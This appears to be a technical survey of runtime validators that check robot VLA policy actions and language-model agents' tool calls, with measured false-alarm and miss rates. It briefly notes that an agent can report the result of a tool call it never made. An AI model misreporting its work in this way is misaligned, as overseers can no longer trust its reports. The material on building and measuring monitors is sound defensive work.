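# Runtime validators for neural policy outputs and how to measure their false alarms and misses

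## What a runtime validator does and the errors it looks for

A runtime validator is a program that checks the actions of a machine-learned controller while the controller is running. The controller, or policy, is a trained model that maps observations, and often a written instruction, to actions. Many current robot policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a sentence such as "put the blue carton on the conveyor" into arm movements. Other policies are language models that act by calling software tools. Such policies can perform well on average and still fail abruptly, and no test before deployment covers every situation. The validator therefore scores or tests what the policy proposes during operation, then lets it pass or raises an alarm.

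The idea of a runtime validator comes from dependability engineering, the study of systems that must keep working when parts of them fail. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes that field's safety monitors as mechanisms that observe a system's inputs, states, outputs and surroundings, and that sit at critical decision points so that only safe states pass downstream. Machine-learning researchers developed similar devices more or less separately, and papers use "monitor", "detector" and "guardrail" for much the same thing.

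### One action, from camera to motor

For example, a wheeled robot with an arm might move cartons from warehouse shelves to a conveyor. Its cameras photograph the shelf, and the policy combines the picture with the instruction to produce an action chunk, a short sequence of movements covering perhaps the next half second. The validator checks the chunk, which would otherwise go straight to the motor controller. If the chunk passes, the arm executes it (often only the first part), the cameras take a new picture, and the cycle repeats. In a language-model agent, the validator similarly checks the model's tool call before a program runs it.

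The check has to fit inside this cycle. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports that its check takes a median of 2.18 milliseconds per policy call on one processor core of a small robot computer. That is 0.44% of the time between calls, so the calls are about half a second apart. The measured time excludes reading the policy's features.

The errors a validator can catch depend on its inputs. A validator that receives only the observation can measure how far an image is from the training images, but it can't check the movement that will follow. If it receives only the action, it can check speeds and joint angles, but it also needs the positions of the arm and the shelf to rule out a collision. Many recent validators use the policy's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between image and action. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) converts them into one number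 for how likely the task is to fail. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations separately for each of two cameras and for the instruction, joins the averages into a list of 6,144 numbers, and feeds that list at every step to a small network that keeps a memory of earlier steps.

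A validator may also use an independent estimate of the physical state, such as one from a laser scanner on the robot's base. Independence is valuable because glare that corrupts the policy's camera image also corrupts any check that relies on the same image. But an independent estimate is not always available because, as Dario and colleagues point out, there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network for complex vision tasks.

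A validator's output can be a single bit. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, defines a failure detector as a function that takes the states and actions so far and returns "ok" or "failure". Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review whose author founded a company in this business, lists more possible decisions: authorize, modify, block, fall back and escalate. For the carton robot, these would mean executing the chunk, slowing it down, refusing it, switching to a simple hand-written routine that withdraws the arm, or calling a person. Most detectors for VLA models only raise the alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, insist that predicting failure is a separate problem from choosing what to do next, whether a stop, a recovery movement, a new plan or a handover.

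A detector in Agia's sense evaluates the run so far, so its alarm may come after a bad movement and prevent only later ones. A geometric check on the proposed action chunk can stop the bad movement itself, if the fault is detectable from geometry.

### Four kinds of trouble

Distribution drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct actions, that shows only across many observations. For example, if warehouse lamps dim and dust settles on the camera lens over a winter, January's pictures as a group differ from September's, though no single picture looks odd. The correct action can also change while the pictures stay the same. If a supplier starts to pack heavier goods in the old cartons, the grip that was right in September is too weak in January.

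An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input unlike those on which the policy was trained, such as a picture of a carton wrapped in mirrored foil when the training data contain nothing like it. The boundary between OOD inputs and others is vague. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened an image classifier's test pictures in steps, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. These results don't show at which step the pictures left the distribution.

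Next, the policy outputs a reach for a carton that would pass through the steel upright of the shelf. This is a hallucinated action, one that the real state does not permit. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) uses the term only for violations of physical or environmental constraints, such as passing through a solid obstacle or exceeding the joints' limits. The counterpart in a language-model agent is a call to a tool that does not exist.

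Finally, the arm moves smoothly and within every limit, but lifts the green carton instead of the blue one beside it. This is an in-range wrong action, which is permitted and looks normal but is wrong for the task. Soh and Lim use a related but broader term, "plan hallucination", for a whole sequence of actions that breaks a constraint or misses the goal. The sequences that miss the goal without breaking a constraint are roughly the in-range kind. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem, in which a policy "confidently and consistently" takes actions that do not solve the task.

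Drift and OOD describe the policy's inputs, and one can establish either by comparing the new data with the training data, without running the policy. Hallucination and wrongness describe its actions, and one can establish them only by comparing an action with the state of the world or with the task. A single event can therefore carry two labels. If glare from the mirrored foil hides the shelf upright and the policy then reaches through the upright, the event is both an OOD input and a hallucinated action. The robot may also lift the foil-wrapped carton without trouble, in which case the input is OOD but the action is correct.

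Guérin and colleagues measured how often out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs coincide with errors in image classifiers. They had built the test sets themselves and knew which pictures were OOD, so they could simulate a perfect detector that rejects every OOD picture and no familiar one. Across 27 test sets and two networks, they counted how many of the classifier's errors this detector would reject. Even when the OOD pictures showed kinds of object that the classifier had no label for, so that every answer to them was wrong, the detector in most cases missed more than 7% of all errors, because the classifier also erred on familiar pictures. With changed lighting, blur or deliberate tampering, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. The percentages do not carry over to robot policies, since the study tested older image classifiers, but the distinction between OOD inputs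 and errors does. Agia likewise notes that a difference in what a robot observes need not lead to failure.

### Benign and harmful shift

The same gap exists for whole populations of inputs. *Failing Loudly* (2018), an early comparison of methods for detecting shift, observed that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) defined the distinction precisely in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. A shift is harmful if the model's expected error, on a chosen measure, is higher on the new data than on the old by more than a chosen tolerance. Otherwise it is benign. Suppose the carton robot failed on 4% of picks in September and its owner tolerates an increase of two percentage points. A change to dimmer lamps is then benign if the failure rate rises to 5% and harmful if it rises to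 9%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should ignore benign shifts in the data. Their test gives a warning only when a cautious low estimate of the present error exceeds a cautious high estimate of the old error plus the tolerance. To run it, someone must check whether at least some of the model's outputs were right. For the robot, this means recording which cartons reached the conveyor, so evidence of harm builds up only as failures happen.

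Detectors that examine only inputs need no such record, but they cannot distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines models for tabular data on four datasets, including hospital readmissions and credit defaults, where the shift reduced accuracy by less than about 4.8 points, the study's threshold for harm. Given one shifted and one unshifted sample, each of five standard shift detectors ranked the shifted one as more unusual at least 90% of the time. The detectors were right that the data had changed, but an operator who retrained the model at every such alarm would have gained little.

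Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the policy. *OGAM* (2026) took four VLA policies that all succeeded on ten standard instructions and reworded the instructions while keeping the scene and starting position fixed. In 130 attempts each, success fell to 48% for the policy OpenVLA but only to 92% for π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence. With a tolerance of ten points, the same rewording is harmful for OpenVLA and benign for π0.5.

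### Counting false alarms and misses

We can measure a validator by letting the policy run and comparing alarms with outcomes. Suppose the carton robot makes 100 attempts, or episodes, and ten fail. Each episode lasts from the start of a task to success, failure or timeout.

| | Episode failed | Episode succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| No alarm | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

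The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases on which the validator raises an alarm, here 9 of 90, or 10%. The miss rate is the share of bad cases on which it raises no alarm, here 2 of 10, or 20%. Papers often call the false-alarm rate the false-positive rate, and instead of the miss rate they report the true-positive rate, or recall, which is 100% minus the miss rate, here 80%. The false-alarm rate and the miss rate each have a column total as the denominator. Dividing the 9 false alarms by the top-row total of 17 gives the share of alarms that are false, which is more than half even though the false-alarm rate is only 10%.

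Errors can be counted by episode or by single step, and the two counts differ. Agia counts by episode. An alarm at any step of a failed run is a detection, and a successful run counts as correctly passed only if no step triggers an alarm. Evaluations can include very few episodes. On a stove task with a physical robot, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports catching 8 of 11 failures and raising a false alarm in 1 of 8 successful runs, for a miss rate of 27% and a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. One more false alarm would have doubled the false-alarm rate.

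Most alarms are based on a score that the validator computes at each step. The score is higher when failure seems more likely, and the validator raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. Podolinsky and colleagues note that the score need not be a probability. The detection time is the first step at which the score reaches the threshold; *Progress Probes P²* (2026) sets it to infinity if the score never does. A lower threshold catches more failures but interrupts more successful runs. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) reports this tradeoff for a detector on π0.5, tested on 2,772 episodes, of which 135 failed. At a threshold of 0.99, the detector flagged 80% of the failures, with a false-alarm rate of 2.0%. At 0.9, it flagged 96%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.1%. The lower threshold therefore caught about 22 more failures and interrupted about 108 more successful episodes.

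Each threshold gives a different pair of rates, so researchers like a summary that doesn't depend on one, usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of failures caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the chance that a random bad case scores above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Say two failed episodes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failed episode scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC also depends on the unit being scored. The π0.5 detector reached 0.977 by episode and 0.908 by single camera frame.

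None of these numbers measures whether the alarm came in time, which depends on when the failure began. Podolinsky and colleagues place the failure onset where the policy makes an obvious mistake, or where progress stalls so badly that somebody has to step in. The early detection rate is the share of failed episodes in which the alarm comes no later than the onset. If five of the carton robot's eight correct alarms meet that condition, the rate is 5 of 10, or 50%, because *EgoOddball* (2026) specifies dividing by all failed episodes, including those without any alarm.

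Other timing measures look similar but are calculated differently. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) averages the gap between alarm and onset, as a fraction of the episode's length, over detected failures only, so missed failures don't affect the average. By that measure, one version of the SAFE detector raised its alarms an average of 27% of an episode after onset on tasks absent from its training. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* reports early alarms on 48% of the failing episodes in one set of simulated tasks, but "early" there means before the time at which the shortest successful run ended, so an alarm can count as early even if the failure has already happened.

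## Checking robot actions against physical limits

A validator can catch many hallucinated actions by comparing them with the limits of the robot and its surroundings before the robot moves. The simplest checks need only the action itself, while the most demanding also need a current map of the room and an estimate of the map's error.

### Format, rate of change and joint limits

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety check to policies whose actions each consist of six numbers for the change in the hand's position and orientation, plus a gripper command. For actions like these, a format check confirms that all the values are present and finite. A range check confirms that each value lies between a fixed minimum and maximum, for example that the hand moves at most 5 cm per step. These checks catch corrupted output and large unit errors, such as millimetres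 in place of metres. They don't catch a 3 cm step that would drive the hand into the steel upright of a shelf, because the step is within the allowed range.

A rate check also needs the previous action. Suppose the hand moves 4 cm to the left in one step and 4 cm to the right in the next, at 20 steps per second. Both steps are in range, but the reversal changes the hand's velocity by 1.6 m/s in a twentieth of a second, an acceleration of more than three times gravity. Such jumps can occur where one action chunk ends and the next begins. A rate check catches them but passes a smooth movement in the wrong direction. If its limit is tight, it can reject a justified sudden stop.

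Whether the arm can perform a hand movement depends on its current posture, so the validator needs a model of the robot to convert the movement into joint angles (inverse kinematics). Under the formal test in *The Law of Task-Achieving Body Motion* (2026), a robot can perform a motion if, at every moment, the positions, velocities and accelerations of its joints are within their limits and no part of the robot collides with another part. The condition has to hold throughout the motion because a nearly outstretched arm may have to turn a joint very fast to move the hand a few centimetres. The test rejects a reach for a carton that is too far away, but it passes one that hits the shelf, because the model contains only the robot.

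Self-collision is a particular problem for two-armed robots. In *CoFreeVLA*, Liu, Ou and Zhang (2026) trained a small network to estimate the risk that a planned movement brings the arms, or an arm and a held object, into contact. For the initial training, a geometry program labelled 200,000 simulated examples by measuring distances between 3D models. During operation, the validator blocks the policy when the estimated risk exceeds 0.85 and lets it resume when the risk falls to 0.30. With one policy, blocking alone reduced the share of trials with a self-collision from 62% to 42%, but it also stopped 17% of control steps. In one false alarm, the validator interrupted a valid movement to pull the cap off a pen, which requires the two hands to come very close together, and the attempt failed.

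### Collisions along the whole path

To predict a collision with the shelf, a validator needs the position and shape of nearby objects, and it has to test the entire movement. The survey *Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that a reachability check covers only the target pose. The carton robot's hand may fit behind the steel shelf upright even though the proposed path to that spot passes through the upright. The validator also has to check the forearm, the elbow and any carton in the gripper for collisions.

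An action chunk covers only a short time, so a collision may happen after it ends. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, extended the prediction to a whole skill, such as pushing a plate to the front of a stove. They ran each skill by itself in simulation, kept 37 to 89 successful runs, and divided the workspace into 1 cm cubes. For each cube, they computed the share of runs in which the arm, the gripper or a carried object passed through it. Before the skill starts, their check raises an alarm if a displaced object occupies a cube that at least 5% of the runs crossed.

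The method works because the policy repeats the same motion even when an object is in the way. After the robot opened a drawer, the plate-pushing skill of the policy π0.5 hit the drawer in 10 of 10 trials. It did so just as often when the researchers erased the drawer from the camera images, and it succeeded in 10 of 10 trials once they closed the drawer. Across 640 handoffs from one skill to another, the overlap between objects and the recorded volume predicted collisions with an AUROC of 0.946. The AUROC was 0.944 when a single depth image replaced the simulator's exact object positions. A policy that adapted its path to obstacles would be harder to predict in this way.

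Some systems correct a dangerous movement instead of rejecting it. A safety filter changes the action by the smallest amount needed to keep the robot clear of obstacles. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) applied such a filter to the full arm and any held object, and raised π0.5's collision-avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2% on a simulated benchmark with added obstacles. Park and colleagues' filter covers only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit something that the gripper avoids.

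### Stopping distance and stale maps

A moving robot needs room to stop. Or gives the distance as

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m

where v is the speed, τ the delay between sensing and braking, a the braking rate and m a safety margin. At 1.2 m/s with a delay of 0.25 s, the robot travels 0.30 m before the brakes act. Braking at 1.6 m/s² takes another 0.45 m, and a margin of 0.2 m brings the total to 0.95 m. The validator compares this distance with the reliable clearance, which is the measured clearance minus an allowance for error. If a partly hidden aisle leaves a reliable clearance of only 0.8 m, the validator has to block the command or change it. At 1.0 m/s the robot would need 0.76 m, so a slower command would pass.

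Suppose a worker put down a pallet 0.8 m ahead of the robot after the last scan, and the map still shows 3 m of free aisle. The validator compares 3 m with 0.95 m and passes the command at 1.2 m/s. It also passes every later command until the map changes, and the robot hits the pallet in about two-thirds of a second. The rest of the system may offer no protection, as Or points out. A filter for harmful instructions would pass "move to the target pallet", and the motor controller may accept the speed because it relies on the same map.

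The remedy in Or's review is to test the action against every state that the sensor data leave possible. Each constraint is written as a number that is zero or less when the action satisfies it. Here, that number is the stopping distance minus the clearance. The validator finds the largest value over all constraints and possible states, and passes the action only if that value is zero or less. Suppose the stopping distance is 0.95 m. After a fresh scan, the clearance might lie between 2.9 and 3.1 m, so the largest value is 0.95 − 2.9 = −1.95 m and the action passes. If something blocks the sensor's view beyond 0.8 m, the clearance could be as low as 0.8 m, so the largest value is +0.15 m and the validator blocks the action.

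For this rule to help with a stale map, the set of possible states has to grow as the map ages. If trucks in the aisle can move at 1.5 m/s, each second of age reduces the reliable clearance by 1.5 m, and a reading of 3 m is no longer enough after about 1.4 seconds. The rule then has no misses as long as the true state is in the set and the constraints are correct. But it raises many false alarms, since most of the time no truck has come. Measuring again is often better. *Agentic Robotics* describes a system that updates its clearance measurements before the base moves and limits the movement to the free distance.

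Park and colleagues measured in simulation how failing to update the map affects collisions. One version of their filter received the obstacle's exact position at the start of each episode and never updated it. With a stationary obstacle near the target object, this filter cut the collision rate from 88% to 18%, averaged over four groups of tasks. With an obstacle that moved for 1.5 seconds during the episode, it cut the rate only from 76% to 71%. A version that located the objects again at every step brought the rate down to 27%.

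### Why some policies must produce forbidden actions

Soh and Lim prove that better training cannot make these checks unnecessary for a common type of policy, at least in some situations.

They define validity by a function f(s, a), which equals 1 if executing action a from the true state s respects the relevant physical and environmental constraints, and 0 otherwise. For an action chunk, the constraints must hold in every state along the way. An action hallucination is an action for which f is 0, and a plan hallucination is a sequence that contains an action hallucination or does not end in a goal state. Lifting the wrong carton without violating any constraint is only a plan hallucination, so a check of physical limits will not catch it.

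Many VLA policies generate an action by transforming random noise into a movement. The transformation is continuous, so a small enough change in the noise makes only a small change in the movement. Suppose a carton stands behind the shelf upright, and the arm can reach it from the left or from the right. Some noise values produce the left reach and others the right. As the noise changes gradually from a left value to a right value, the movement must at some point pass through the upright. Noise values very close to that point also produce a collision, so a random draw has a probability above zero of producing a forbidden action. This is true even when the policy has complete information about the state, so better cameras would not remove the problem, and neither would more data.

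Soh and Lim also derive a lower bound on this probability, H:

H ≥ Σ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) + W/L) − pᵢ] − q

The sum runs over the separate safe options. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. W is half the smallest distance between any two options, and L is the most the action can change per unit of change in the noise. The bound uses L only for noise within a chosen radius. The term q is the probability that a noise draw falls outside the radius, and pᵢ is the probability that a draw falls inside it and produces option i.

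For two equally likely options and a negligible q, the bound becomes much simpler. Both options have probability p, and every other action is forbidden, so H = 1 − 2p. Inserting this gives 1 − 2p ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + W/L) − 2p. After the terms 2p cancel, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + W/L) can be at most 1/2, so Φ⁻¹(p) is at most −W/L. It follows that p ≤ 1 − Φ(W/L), and therefore

H ≥ 2Φ(W/L) − 1

If the left and right reaches are 10 cm apart, W is 5 cm. A policy that can shift the reach by up to 1 m per unit of noise has W/L = 0.05, and at least 4% of its actions in this state are forbidden. If the policy can shift the reach by only 25 cm per unit, W/L is 0.2 and the minimum rises to 16%. Engineers usually want a smooth policy, but smoother policies have a higher guaranteed minimum of forbidden actions.

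The bound requires normally distributed noise, a finite L for typical draws, and options that are each surrounded by a forbidden zone at least W wide. Very small movements often violate the last condition. A 1 cm step neither commits the arm to one side of the upright nor hits it, so every such step may be safe. Soh and Lim acknowledge this but add that separate options tend to reappear with longer action chunks, which contain more of the reach.

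A policy can escape the bound by always reaching from the left, but then it has no alternative when something blocks that side. It can also make a discrete choice between left and right, then use a separate continuous transformation for each. Gradually changing the noise then can't turn one reach into the other, so nothing forces the arm through the upright. However, the component that makes the choice can still choose a blocked side.

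Soh and Lim tested the theory by training small generative networks on two-dimensional actions, with safe strips separated by forbidden gaps. In a million samples per setting, the share of forbidden actions grew with W/L and could rise roughly in proportion to the number of strips. These results agree with the theory, though the networks were far simpler than a VLA policy.

Forbidden actions are also hard to avoid when the only safe option is narrow. In Soh and Lim's example of grasping a mug from the side, seven numbers describe the action, but good grasps differ only in their height and their angle around the mug. The policy has to get the other five dimensions right to within a tolerance. Halving a small tolerance shrinks the volume of acceptable actions by a factor of about 2⁵, or 32, so the policy has to concentrate its output about 32 times as densely to succeed as often.

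### From the ideal test to measured error rates

Soh and Lim's function f is an ideal because it takes the true state and the true consequences of the action. A real validator has to work with estimated positions, simplified shapes and an imperfect model of motion, which cause both false alarms and misses. Park and colleagues enclose each object in an ellipsoid that includes some empty space, so their filter can obstruct harmless movements. An object outside the cameras' view causes misses. Larger safety margins reduce misses from small position errors, but they add false alarms and don't help with objects absent from the map.

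The chance of a miss also grows if the policy draws a new action after every rejection. Soh and Lim show that the probability of eventually accepting an invalid action is at most the miss rate times the number of attempts. With a miss rate of 2% and five attempts, that probability is at most 10%.

Some validators learn an approximation of f from data. *PhysReflect-VLA* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to predict the next state from an action and a second to reconstruct the action from the change of state. If the reconstruction differs greatly from the original action, the system treats the action as physically implausible. Combined with a module that suggests corrections after errors, this check raised task success by an average of 5.4%. That figure does not measure how many valid actions the check rejected. The check could also miss an impossible movement if both networks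 learned the same errors about the physics.

Ansari, Arthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Motion Feasibility from Point Clouds in Cluttered Environments*, report error rates for a network that predicts whether a robot arm can reach a proposed grasp without a collision. The network's inputs are the grasp and a three-dimensional scan of a cluttered table. They trained it on the results of a motion planner, a program that searches for a collision-free path. The network takes 7.4 milliseconds per grasp, whereas the planner takes 754 milliseconds on average to stop searching when a grasp is infeasible.

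| Test scenes | False-alarm rate (feasible grasps rejected) | Miss rate (infeasible grasps accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| New objects | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Familiar objects, packed more densely | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| New objects in a new layout | 18.9% | 11.8% |

The last row matters most for a robot working in unfamiliar places, but it comes from only three constructed scenes. The rates measure agreement with the planner, which stops after 10,000 iterations. If the planner fails to find an existing path in time, the grasp counts as infeasible, and a network's correct acceptance of it is counted as a miss. The proposed grasps came from an existing dataset, and a policy's own errors may be easier or harder to recognise.

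Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-VLA*, tested a validator on action chunks from a VLA policy. On about 100,000 simulated chunks, it missed 2.0% of the invalid ones and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. A simpler version that applied a threshold to the network's raw score missed 8.4% and rejected 32.7%. "Invalid" has a looser meaning here than in Soh and Lim's definition. The labels come from a second network that estimates how much a chunk improves the task's prospects, with penalties for collisions and dropped objects, so a harmless but useless movement can count as invalid. In 60 successful runs, the validator rejected an average of 16% of the chunks. Some of these may have been poor movements that the robot recovered from, but the figure suggests that false alarms could be more common in operation than the 4.9% on the test set.

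## Checking tool calls by language-model agents before they run

A language-model agent acts by writing a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. The surrounding software, often called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. A call based on false assumptions may name a tool that does not exist, give an argument of the wrong type, or refer to a missing file or record. An agent can also report the result of a call it never made.

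Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, define a hallucinated call in terms of its assumptions. Let φ(a) be the set of conditions that call a takes for granted, and let ψ(p, s) be the result of testing condition p in the current state s. The violated conditions are

H(a, s) = {p in φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false}

and the call is hallucinated if this set contains anything. The definition resembles Soh and Lim's test for robot actions, with files and software packages in place of obstacles. Because a program can look up files and packages exactly, it can test many of these conditions more reliably than a robot can measure a shelf.

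### One call, three checks

In one run that Shan and colleagues traced, a coding agent was fixing a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. At its seventh step, it submitted the command "python reproduce.py" to reproduce the bug. The script began by importing a module named repro_app, which did not exist.

A schema check compares a tool call with the declared list of tools and their arguments. For example, if the agent has a tool for running commands and that tool requires a text argument, a call that supplies text passes.

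A check against recorded state reads the script, finds the import, and searches the project and the installed packages for repro_app. It finds nothing and raises an alarm that names the missing module. In the traced run, the agent then created the missing definitions and fixed the bug.

A learned detector uses the activations the model produces while writing the call to compute a score for how likely the call is to be wrong, without reading the files. If the score reaches the threshold, the detector raises an alarm, but the alarm gives the agent no information about which part of the call is wrong.

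Of the three, only the learned detector could catch other errors. For example, if a user asks for the weather in London and the agent requests it for Manchester, the call still uses an existing tool, a valid argument and a real city.

### What a schema check can and cannot catch

A schema check is close to ideal for catching calls to nonexistent tools. The system in *ToolRLA* (2026) looks up every tool name in a registry before running the call. If the name is missing, the system returns an "unknown_tool" error with the valid names so that the model can correct itself. This check has no misses or false alarms as long as the registry is complete and current.

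A system can also enforce the format while the model is still writing. *ATLAS-RTC* (Cruz, 2026) steers the model away from text that would break the required structure. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this raised the share of calls valid on the first attempt from 28.3% to 58.3%. Cruz points out that a call with valid structure can still have incorrect content.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) replaced one argument in an agent's first call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London. A monitor that reacted to repeated schema and tool errors raised an alarm on 3.2% of the altered runs and 3.5% of unaltered runs on the same tasks, so it could not distinguish between them.

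### StateMirror: testing a call against the workspace

Shan and colleagues first measured how often coding agents make hallucinated calls. They took 80,036 public runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, on bugs in Python projects. To avoid counting the same bug many times, they kept at most one failed and one successful run per bug, which left 4,398 runs with 120,801 calls. They then used automatic rules to pick out suspicious execution errors and commands that the agent's file editor had rejected. Two of the researchers independently compared each candidate with the files as they were at the time of the call, and a third settled disagreements.

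They confirmed 9,595 hallucinated calls, 4,715 from execution errors and 4,880 from editor rejections. These made up 7.9% of all calls, and 43.9% of the runs contained at least one. The true number may be higher, since the search would miss calls that rested on a false assumption but caused no error.

Wrong assumptions about files and folders accounted for 43.3% of the hallucinated calls, and missing Python modules or names for 41.9%. Even a perfect schema check would have caught only the 12.7% that broke a tool's schema.

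StateMirror, the validator that Shan and colleagues built, tests a call in four steps:

1. It converts the call into a standard form that includes the current folder. If the command runs a Python script, it adds the script's source code.
2. It parses the command and code, without running them, to extract the conditions they require. Reading a file requires that the file exists, whereas creating one usually requires only that its folder exists.
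3. It tests each condition by looking at the project's files, the installed packages and the tools' declared arguments, without changing anything.
4. If any condition is false, it issues a warning that names the condition.

StateMirror reads the files again before each call instead of maintaining its own model of the workspace, so it avoids the problem of the robot's stale map. It relies on the last tool response only for the state of the editor, such as which file is open. StateMirror leaves out any condition that depends on a value that only running the code would reveal, and it lets a condition pass when a look-up is inconclusive. Both rules reduce false alarms but cause more misses.

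The main test used 2,508 calls from failed runs of four coding agents. Shan and colleagues replayed each run's earlier edits to restore the files to their state just before the call. Human annotators had judged 1,401 of the calls to be hallucinated and 1,107 not. StateMirror flagged 1,011 of the hallucinated calls, missed 390 and raised 64 false alarms. It caught 72.2% of the hallucinated calls (its recall), and 94.0% of its alarms were correct (its precision).

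| Method | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Precision | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 5.8% | 27.8% | 94.0% | 1.5 ms |
| Same conditions, all assumed false | 89.9% | 2.1% | 57.9% | 0.75 ms |
| Language model as judge (Qwen3.7 Plus) | 29.8% | 46.5% | 69.4% | 17.7 s |
| Language model as judge (Kimi K3) | 16.7% | 55.5% | 77.1% | 16.8 s |

Checking the workspace reduces false alarms. The version in the second row extracts the same conditions but flags them all without testing any, and it raises an alarm on nearly every good call. The language models did worse than StateMirror on both error rates, but they had to judge from a condensed description of the project, so the comparison does not show how well they would do if they could search the files.

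The 5.8% false-alarm rate does not apply to ordinary calls, because all 2,508 calls, including the 1,107 good ones, came from a search for signs of failure. A live trial of 385 tasks gives a better estimate. StateMirror checked 3,829 calls and issued 50 warnings, and 46 of the flagged calls failed immediately when the agent ran them. Even if the other four warnings were false, the rate would be about one false alarm per thousand calls. The trial did not count misses.

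Most misses in the main test arose because StateMirror overlooked a condition, such as one hidden in a command-line option, rather than because it tested a condition wrongly. On 823 hallucinated calls from successful runs, the miss rate rose to 46.8%. Many of those calls failed because of objects or temporary files that exist only while a program runs. These temporary files also cause false alarms, since a file may be absent during the check but created by the command itself before it is needed.

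StateMirror's checks usually add negligible delay, but 5% took longer than 0.3 seconds, and the slowest took 11.7 seconds. Blocking flagged calls on 79 tasks cut the agent's average time by 15.8%, but the agent solved 48 tasks with or without blocking. StateMirror does not block every call with a false condition, because the resulting error can be useful. For example, an agent may run an existing test to find out which package is missing.

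### Detectors that read the model's internals

A learned detector can work without access to files or records if it can read the activations of the model that writes the call. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network as such a detector on Glaive, a public dataset of conversations with tool calls. The tasks included loan calculations, health measurements and price discounts.

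To obtain labels, the original call was removed from each conversation and the model wrote its own. The new call was labelled hallucinated if its tool name or arguments differed from the original after standardization, so a different call that would have worked equally well counts as an error. The detector takes its input from the model's final layer, combining the activations at the start of the tool's name, the average activations over the arguments, and the activations at the closing bracket. The model computes these activations anyway, so the check adds very little computation.

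Noël (2026), in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, used the same dataset but trained no network. The method relies on attention weights, which determine how strongly the model connects each token (a word or part of a word) with the others. Noël treats the tokens as points in a network and computes several measures of its structure. One of them, smoothness, is

S = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (λ Σ‖xᵢ‖²)

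where xᵢ is the model's internal representation of token i and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between tokens i and j. The upper sum runs over all pairs of tokens, and λ is a scaling factor that keeps S between 0 and 1. S is near 1 when strongly connected tokens have similar representations. The detector compares one or more such measures with thresholds, which Noël recommends setting with 50 to 100 labelled calls.

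The table gives results for hallucinated calls. The false-alarm rates follow from the published counts and percentages.

| Detector and model | Hallucinated calls | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer, GPT-OSS-20B | 587 of 2,411 | 86% | 53% | 3% |
| Final layer, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,036 of 2,411 | 71% | 61% | 18% |
| Final layer, Qwen 7B | 333 of 2,000 | 34% | 62% | 24% |
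| Attention, Llama 3.1 8B, general tasks | 217 of 1,000 | 23.6% | 98.2% | 88% |
| Attention, Llama 3.1 8B, finance tasks | 613 of 1,000 | 81.0% | 86.1% | 32% |
| Attention, Mistral 7B, general tasks | 207 of 1,000 | 60.5% | 82.1% | 14% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, the final-layer detector interrupts only 3% of good calls but misses almost half of the bad ones. On Llama's general tasks, the attention detector misses only 4 of 217 bad calls but interrupts a larger share of good ones.

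For that second result, the detector flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls with a precision of 23.6%. Flagging all of them would have caught every hallucination with a precision of 21.7%, which is hardly worse. With an AUROC of 0.541, the measure barely separates good calls from bad ones. Noël nevertheless describes the result as near-perfect detection and argues that in safety-critical uses a miss is far worse than a false alarm. The Mistral result is much more useful, with an AUROC of 0.900. The finance result also looks strong, but 61.3% of those calls were hallucinated, and a high share of hallucinations raises precision by itself.

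Healy and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which asks the model for the same call three times and checks whether the answers agree. On GPT-OSS-20B, its precision was 100% and its recall was 79%, both higher than the final-layer detector's. Reading activations is faster and takes less compute, but it was less accurate in this test.

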